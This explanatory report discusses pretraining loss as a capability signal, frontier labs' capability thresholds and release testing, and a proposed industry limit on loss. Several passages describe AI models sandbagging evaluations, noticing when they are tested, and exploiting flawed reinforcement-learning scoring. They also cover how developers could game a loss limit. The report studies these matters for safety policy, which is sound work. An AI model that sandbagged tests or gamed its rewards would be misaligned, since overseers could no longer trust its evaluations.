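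Kaplan's argument amounts to treating loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Post-training then adds an amount that the loss doesn't reveal. One can write this as

$$S = g(L) + R, \qquad R \ge 0$$

where S is the model's capability score, g(L) is the score that a model with loss L would get with only basic post-training, and R is the gain from further post-training. A lower loss raises g(L), but R can be anywhere from zero to very large.

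The examples show that loss can't give a useful upper bound on a model's score. At a loss of about 0.90, the bound would have to be at least 149, which is 22 points above GPT-4o's score. A developer who knew only the loss would learn very little from that bound. The Sonnets' scores differ less, but they still span 10 points.

There is much less evidence for the lower bound. The Sonnets can't be used to test it, because any bound of 130 or less would fit all three. A test needs models with different losses and similar, fairly basic post-training, to see whether the one with lower loss scores higher. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the closest match, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher, as the lower bound implies. But this is only one pair, and the two models probably differ in their post-training too.

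Taken strictly, the bound is false for benchmark scores. A model that has only been pretrained may not answer in the required format, and poor post-training can make a model worse, so R can be negative. The bound makes more sense as a claim about what a competent developer could get out of a model.

Even then, the bound applies to general ability and not to each skill, as the split in MMLU scores among Zhao and colleagues' copies of one small model suggests. The bound also depends on the training data, because a developer could make a model very good at predicting code and poor at everything else.

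Kaplan's position seems right within those limits. A company should expect a more capable model after a large drop in loss, but it can't assume that capability has stayed the same just because loss has.

### Why the indices show no break in 2026

If lower loss raises capability, the capability indices should suddenly rise faster when loss suddenly starts falling faster, unless something offsets the effect. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in either Epoch AI's index or its own, MCI.

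The indices sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat, but not in 2026, when its loss fell faster. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

The size of the missing effect can be estimated roughly from GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year from pretraining alone, four times the recent growth of Epoch AI's index from all causes.

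Nothing like this has happened. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The exchange rate comes from only two models and could well be lower for stronger ones, but it would have to be much lower for the effect to disappear.

The arbitrary scale of an index doesn't explain the discrepancy either. Smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so a sevenfold change in slope would still be sevenfold.

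METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Better use of output can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, and the balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models.

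Here is an invented example, in which three successive models answer the same problems with and without time to reason:

| Model | Loss | Success when answering at once | Success after long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 30% | 35% |
| B | 0.90 | 30% | 60% |
| C | 0.76 | 55% | 85% |

Success after long reasoning rises by 25 points from A to B and again from B to C, so an index built on it would show steady progress. But the first gain comes from making better use of the model's output, and the second comes from better pretraining.

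This explains the missing break only if gains from longer reasoning slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. That would be an unlikely coincidence, though less so if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reasoning to pretraining. Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same low limit on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should show a break in 2026.

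### Anthropic's curve is smoother

Anthropic's loss curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's.

METR thinks Anthropic's loss has probably fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. This gives some support to gw's explanation, since a company that had kept improving its pretraining would have had less of a backlog to clear.

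Loss and capability improved together in the November model. Its loss is well below that of earlier Claude models, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

机器之心 also quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so the company's progress did not depend on ever larger training runs. This would be consistent with better recipes having lowered the loss, although the published curve can't separate their effect from that of compute.

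### What sped up Anthropic's progress

Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's index started to rise faster in late 2025. METR's October 2026 assessment examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Many people attribute the faster progress to coding agents that help with the research.

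Outsiders can't fully check this explanation. METR had access to private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to interpret it.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a simpler explanation, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole frontier doubling its speed twice. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the growth rate of the best score on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled because OpenAI accelerated, while Anthropic's trend did not change. Anthropic's growth rate then roughly doubled in late 2025.

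Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, can't explain what happened at Anthropic a year later.

This argument is good because it explains two similar changes with one cause. It also fits OpenAI's trend, which shows no second acceleration in late 2025, when its researchers presumably had capable coding agents as well. Kaplan's data are slight evidence against it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7 points more than its predecessor at nearly the same loss. Post-training was already producing large gains months before the break, although Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning much further after that.

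Part of the change may also come from a larger model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how far Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead on Epoch AI's index and considers whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of AECI scores and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. With so few models, the choice of which to include can change the estimated slope considerably, and dprkay's version leaves out the Sonnets.

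If AI assistance had mainly improved pretraining, Anthropic's loss should have started to fall faster at about the time its index scores started to rise faster. METR sees only a mild acceleration in the decline of loss, and not until 2026. This suggests that the gains of late 2025 came mostly from post-training, as nostalgebraist's explanation requires. But coding agents may have helped Anthropic improve its reinforcement learning, for example by writing training tasks, in which case both explanations are partly right.

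The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Adopting large-scale reinforcement learning could raise the rate of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising it. nostalgebraist considers Anthropic's scores since the break roughly linear, which looks more like a one-time increase in the rate, but the data are noisy and cover only about a year.

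## How indicators and task tests enter release decisions

The largest AI companies use capability thresholds to decide whether to release a stronger model and with what safeguards. These thresholds are levels of ability, set in advance, that trigger safeguards or a halt. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research.

### What triggers a test and what decides the result

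Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The company weighs all its evidence in a Risk Report, published every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, doesn't specify tests or pass marks.

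Anthropic must also publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly assessed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks by pursuing its own goals or automating research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. After preliminary tests of its successor,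 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out Critical.

OpenAI plans to run automated tests often and more rigorous "deep dives" less often, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The company records the results in what its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls Capabilities Reports, and an internal group of leaders then recommends which safeguards to require.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, pairs each threshold with early-warning tests that have an alert level below the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold but that a later version might within months, and it planned more frequent tests.

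Developers usually start with the evidence that takes the least work to gather. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the industry group's members, sets out three kinds of assessment. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it judged safe. If the new model is stronger, the developer can test it for the specific skills that experts think most people lack and would need to cause severe harm. If the model has those skills, the developer can simulate the threat, for example by measuring how much better novices do at a harmless version of the task with the model than without it.

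The Forum also suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, before benchmarks are informative. So developers can use leading indicators to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they rely on task results and expert judgement to decide whether it has reached a threshold. None of the thresholds described here is set as a level of pretraining loss, although some proposals from late 2026 would add one that is.

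### Re-testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute

Anthropic once scheduled its tests using a leading indicator called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Doubling the compute and using methods twice as efficient counts as a fourfold rise. Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic re-tested after every fourfold rise and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should flag a model while it was still a sixfold rise short of the dangerous ability. Because four is less than six, a model that was narrowly not flagged at one test would still lack the dangerous ability at the next, provided that ability rose predictably with effective compute.

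In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but replaced the three-month limit with six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the buffer because it could not estimate one with confidence. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

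The February 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced the fourfold rule with the schedule of Risk Reports and the extra analyses for unusually capable models. The drawback is that people can more easily disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable" than about whether compute has risen fourfold. But a trigger based on pretraining would have missed some of the largest recent gains, such as OpenAI's from GPT-4o to o3.

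### A jump between two tests

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and sets an alarm at 20%. The model scores 5% on one test and 50% on the next, after a fourfold rise in effective compute. It reached both thresholds between the two tests, so the developer got no early warning.

If the score follows an item-response curve, with the log of the odds of success rising steadily with the log of effective compute, the scores in between are:

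| Effective compute since the last test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 times | 5% |
| 1.4 times | 10% |
| 2 times | 19% |
| 2.8 times | 32% |
| 4 times | 50% |

Testing after every doubling would not help, because the developer would see 19%, just below the alarm threshold, and then 50%. Testing after every 1.4-fold rise would set off the alarm at 32%.

The developer could also set the alarm at a lower score. To be sure of a warning, it has to set the alarm no higher than the score a model gets one testing interval before it becomes dangerous. In this example, the highest safe setting is 5% with a fourfold interval, 19% with a twofold one and 32% with a 1.4-fold one. In practice, the developer doesn't know how fast the score will rise, so it has to guess at a safe level.

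Lowering the alarm threshold and running more tests both cause more false alarms. On a test of 100 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 3% has an 18% chance of setting off an alarm at 5% by luck, but would practically never set off one at 20%. If the developer runs four independent tests with the alarm at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 55%. Other models will reach a true success rate of 5% but then improve slowly, so the developer will prepare safeguards long before it needs them.

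Developers can use easier sub-tasks to get a warning without setting the alarm so low. If a hacking task has five steps and a model gets each one right with the same independent probability, a success rate of 5% on the whole task corresponds to 55% on each step, and 50% corresponds to 87%. A developer that tests the steps separately can set its alarm at 50% per step, which a model reaches when it completes only 3% of whole tasks. A 50% success rate is also much easier to measure accurately than a 3% one. However, a model may be able to do each step in isolation but not combine them, so this alarm will go off for some models that pose little danger.

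### Why a failed test can understate ability

Even a well-timed test can miss an ability if the testers don't bring out the model's best performance. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Testers who make too few attempts can also miss an ability that a persistent user would find.

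A model may also score low because it refuses a dangerous request that it could fulfil, or because it deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both before they treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks an ability. Further post-training, better tools or better prompts can also add abilities after a test. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

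Developers can correct for some of this. They can finetune a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses, or train it on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues found that finetuning can reveal an ability in a model too weak to show it otherwise, so developers can also use it to anticipate what a stronger model will do. If a program can check the answers, they can also measure a low success rate directly, as PassUntil does.

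How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the threat. Someone who steals a model's weights can finetune it, but an ordinary customer may be limited to prompts and repeated attempts. A test that assumes finetuning could overstate what that customer can do. Since 2024, Anthropic has aimed to match the effort it expects from real adversaries, which seems sensible, though it has to guess how much effort that will be.

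### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Millions of people may use a model after release, so the developer also has to worry about behaviour too rare to appear in testing. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same sample by measuring each query's elicitation probability. This is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour, whether or not it does so on a particular attempt. They convert each probability p to a score,

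$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and look only at the queries with the highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest score should rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries increases tenfold. A developer can therefore fit a straight line to the riskiest test queries and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

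Suppose that the riskiest query in a typical batch of 100 has a probability of one in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 1,000. On this scale, each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.75:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answers, but after a million queries the developer should expect someone to have found a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in 20.

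Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to decide a close case. The method also depends on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Someone who keeps refining an attack until it works could find a much riskier query than forecast.

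### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 showed what a developer can do when its tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was sufficiently far from every threshold. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to apply stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and check that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

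Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it did not find that the model definitely had. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. As a precaution, Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, on the same day with the lower level of safeguards.

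This was a reasonable response to an uncertain result, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as adding them to a safe one, a developer should add them whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. Anthropic could do this because it had already developed the safeguards.

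### Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and the AECI trend

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to test because it partly concerns the company's rate of progress. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed without such help, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

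Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the rate would require an 81-fold rise in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic clarified this on 2 April 2026, five days before it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

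To judge whether progress had sped up, Anthropic plotted its models' scores on AECI, its internal capability index, and compared the slopes before and after a break. The answer depended on which model it chose as the start of the faster trend:

| Start of the faster trend | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
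| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One ratio is below the required factor of two, and the other is more than four. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview was announced, so the steeper slope is based on very little data.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold because it attributed the jump to human research rather than AI assistance. It did not publish the details, so outsiders could not check this. In an informal poll, its staff reported that AI was making them around four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the rate of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would already speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. If he was right, Anthropic was much closer to its threshold than it believed.

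Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later. It scored 1.0 point above the trend through earlier Claude models, which was within the normal margin of error. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it did not change Anthropic's estimate of progress at the frontier. Its score was only weak evidence that AI was not speeding up research, because Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to a model released so soon afterwards, even if staff had been using it internally for some weeks.

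### A threshold met by expectation

The August Risk Report still put Anthropic below the threshold for automated research, but SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident about this than before. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated, from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, that progress had sped up 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

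*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's own study of the AECI trend gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. No test against a factor of two can be decisive with that much uncertainty. The estimate also depends on who has the data, since adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

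On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on acceleration it expects.

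This provision is important because a capability index is a lagging indicator of research speed. If progress doubles from 15.5 to 31 points a year, a new model will be only 2.6 points above the old trend after two months, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The research that produced the model happened earlier still. In another version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. However, relying on expectations makes it impossible for outsiders to check the basis for a decision. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

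Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment because it believed a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones to set the pace of development. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

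It does plan extra measures at this threshold, such as ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of danger. If a Risk Report on a model that crosses the threshold omits information outsiders need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see the full version.

### How much assurance the tests provide

Critics argue that tests can no longer show that a leading model is below a threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR could not use these results to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from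 Anthropic.

Outside evaluators now rely heavily on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used a similar mix of evidence. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

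Critics have also challenged how companies reason from their tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in its August report without changing its conclusions.

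Anthropic acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

The company replies that fixed tests were never a good way to decide, because they can miss new dangers or raise needless alarms, and the best tests change too quickly to write into a policy. Since 2024, it has instead required an argument, based on all the available evidence, that a model is far enough from a threshold. When it can't make that argument, it can add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger.

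Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes one release decision. Anthropic judged that the model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare experts in developing a new weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and limited Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to people and organisations it had vetted.

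This is a good reply where effective safeguards exist and have small drawbacks compared with the harm they prevent. If an alarm about biological weapons is mistaken, the company blocks some harmless questions. The reply is less convincing for automated research, where much of the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model. The equivalent precaution there would be to use the model less or slow down, which a company racing its competitors has strong reasons to avoid. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

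## Proposals to limit development by pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own models against their own capability thresholds, most of which each concern a specific danger. In the essay that revealed OpenAI's pretraining losses, Pachocki called for all the leading developers to share a limit on general progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed it but thought pretraining loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

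### Pachocki's argument

The key passage, which Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes at length, makes four claims:

1. Surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text.
2. Pretraining loss measures this kind of progress, however much of the research AI systems do themselves.
3. Developers should expect further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. Current methods of checking how models behave will meanwhile get less reliable, because models will more often notice that someone is testing them.
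4. Developers should therefore agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. They would then set further limits in the same way.

Pachocki usually writes about compression instead of prediction, but the two are equivalent. An ideal compression program needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p. Dividing a loss by 0.693, the natural log of 2, converts it to bits. Storing OpenAI's code would take about 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5, about 1.31 with GPT-4, and almost exactly one with a model whose loss was 0.68 to 0.70.

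The claim about automation matters because Pachocki expects AI to do more of the research. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports his warning that an avalanche of breakthroughs in pretraining methods could come as early as 2027, and that safety work probably won't keep up. Such breakthroughs would lower the loss, but a rule about staff numbers or the size of training runs might miss them.

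*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He suggests only one possible milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that nobody has said who would check compliance, and that Altman's praise doesn't make the proposal OpenAI's policy. The limits would also depend on "other measurements", which Pachocki doesn't define in that passage.

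These gaps could soon matter. If loss kept falling at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At OpenAI's average rate since GPT-4, the same drop would take a year and a half.

### Gains that a limit on loss would allow

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't capture capability gained through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

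The essay already includes Pachocki's reply that other methods mostly harness the intelligence pretraining creates, so better prediction remains the source of new abilities even when reinforcement learning brings them out.

For someone worried about misuse, whether gains from post-training run out when pretraining loss stays fixed matters more than whether o3's abilities come from pretraining or reinforcement learning. If the gains do run out, a limit on loss would eventually limit ability too, though perhaps at a much higher level than the developers had intended.

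The best estimate of how much progress would continue under a loss limit comes from Ivanov's study of 19 open reasoning models. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open reasoning models. At these rates, two years under a limit would bring about 14 points of progress instead of 27.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and that this might be the right amount of slowdown. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies, however. They would put more effort into post-training if it were their only way to improve models, which would make the limit less effective. But the limit could instead be more effective than estimated, because some developers of open models may have improved them by training on the outputs of stronger closed models,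 and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Ivanov also fitted a straight line to 18 months of data, which can't show whether the gains would eventually level off.

Kaplan is also concerned about effort shifting to reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk, Kaplan thinks, of producing models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. If the scoring has a flaw, training can reward the model for exploiting it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

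This is a good objection to a limit on loss alone. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, whose "other measurements" could include one that rises with reinforcement learning. Companies are scaling up reinforcement learning even without a limit, so the extra risk depends on how much more of it they would do under one. If good environments are scarcer than computing power, a company that moves computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning may use worse environments.

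In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether OpenAI means to allow all post-training. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is fundamentally insufficient, and would first stop all training until developers have agreed on rules. Mowshowitz is more favourable, writing on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase that loss misses at least half the picture but still seems highly useful. The blog also quotes Cotra, who calls loss a natural metric to track and to set limits around under many possible schemes.

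### Making the loss worse on purpose

Developers normally try to lower the loss during training, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to raise it, or at least the figure they report. Kaplan argues that a company could do this with almost no downside. According to oaoage, it could do so through its choice of how to train the model or how to format the test.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token that contains a Z, so a single such token in the test makes its average loss infinite, even though the model could be as capable as any other.

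Another version would be harder to notice in the figures. Suppose a company trains its model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step. This multiplies the probability of every real token by 0.9 and adds 0.105 (−ln 0.9) to the loss, so a true loss of 0.69 would be reported as about 0.80. The software that runs the model can skip the meaningless token, so customers would see no difference.

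An auditor with access to the model could skip it too and recover the 0.69 figure. It would be harder to deal with a company that stopped pretraining just above the limit, continued training on similar text and called this post-training. The rules would have to define where pretraining ends, which is already unclear because many developers now finish it with a midtraining stage.

Davidmanheim replies that a pretrained model's loss is harder to cheat on than most other plausible measures, though a company could easily cheat by deliberately sabotaging its results on a known text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also consider loss gameable, but less so than a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a convincing argument that its model is safe.

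Both replies seem right, but they help only if someone outside the company measures the loss. A company that measures its own loss on its private text could use any of these tricks with little risk of discovery.

### The tokenizer problem

A common limit also requires a common unit. OpenAI and Anthropic both report loss per token, but they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text:

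| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Total loss | 225 | 240 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.240 |

Model B has a lower loss per token than Model A, but it is worse at predicting the text. Its tokens are shorter, so its larger total loss is divided among more of them. A limit that bars losses below 0.85 per token would stop B, the weaker model, and allow A.

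The same arithmetic means companies could also evade a limit by changing tokenizers. If the developer of B switched to one that cut the text into 250 tokens, and the model predicted the text equally well, its loss per token would rise from 0.80 to 0.96.

Davidmanheim thinks this problem would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would have a lower loss per token and seem closer to any fixed limit than they were. Three people associated with OpenAI (Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam) quickly replied that the essay was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Davidmanheim answered that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

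Dividing loss by bytes fixes the arithmetic, as OpenAI's defenders argue, but each company still measures loss on its own code. A shared public text would not work for long because companies could train on it, deliberately or by accident. An auditor would need to keep the text secret and replace it regularly.

Ivanov's study is some evidence that such a comparison is feasible. Ivanov adjusted for differences between tokenizers and used nine datasets newer than anything the models had trained on, in three groups (web text, code and miscellaneous). The main result was similar for each group. This also makes it less likely that using only code distorts OpenAI's curve, although the study covered only open models. Losses on the individual datasets agreed less well, so whether a model near the limit had crossed it might depend on the text the auditor picked.

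### Where to put the first limit

The range of 0.68 to 0.70 comes from extending a recent trend, and Pachocki admits not knowing which abilities will appear in that range. Larsen and colleagues list "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. If a model's loss drops below 0.70, a safety team learns that it should worry, but not whether to test for hacking or biology skills.

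Pachocki could reply that developers can test only for dangers someone has thought of, and the essay warns that they may not be testing for the next abilities. A general measure such as pretraining loss could give a reason to stop even when no specific test shows a danger. This is a fair argument for some limit, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.70 over 0.72 or 0.65.

The choice is harder because nobody knows the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code, the floor below which loss cannot fall. If the floor is 0.5, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the loss above it. If the floor is 0.6, the same fall removes 44%. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that close to the floor even a tiny drop in loss can bring a large gain in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of loss might therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

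### Research that accumulates behind a limit

A company that obeys a limit can still run experiments. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Anthropic's warning that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman considers this a basic flaw of any rule that restricts which models a company may train. Methods would keep improving, and if China stole them, the agreement would probably collapse.

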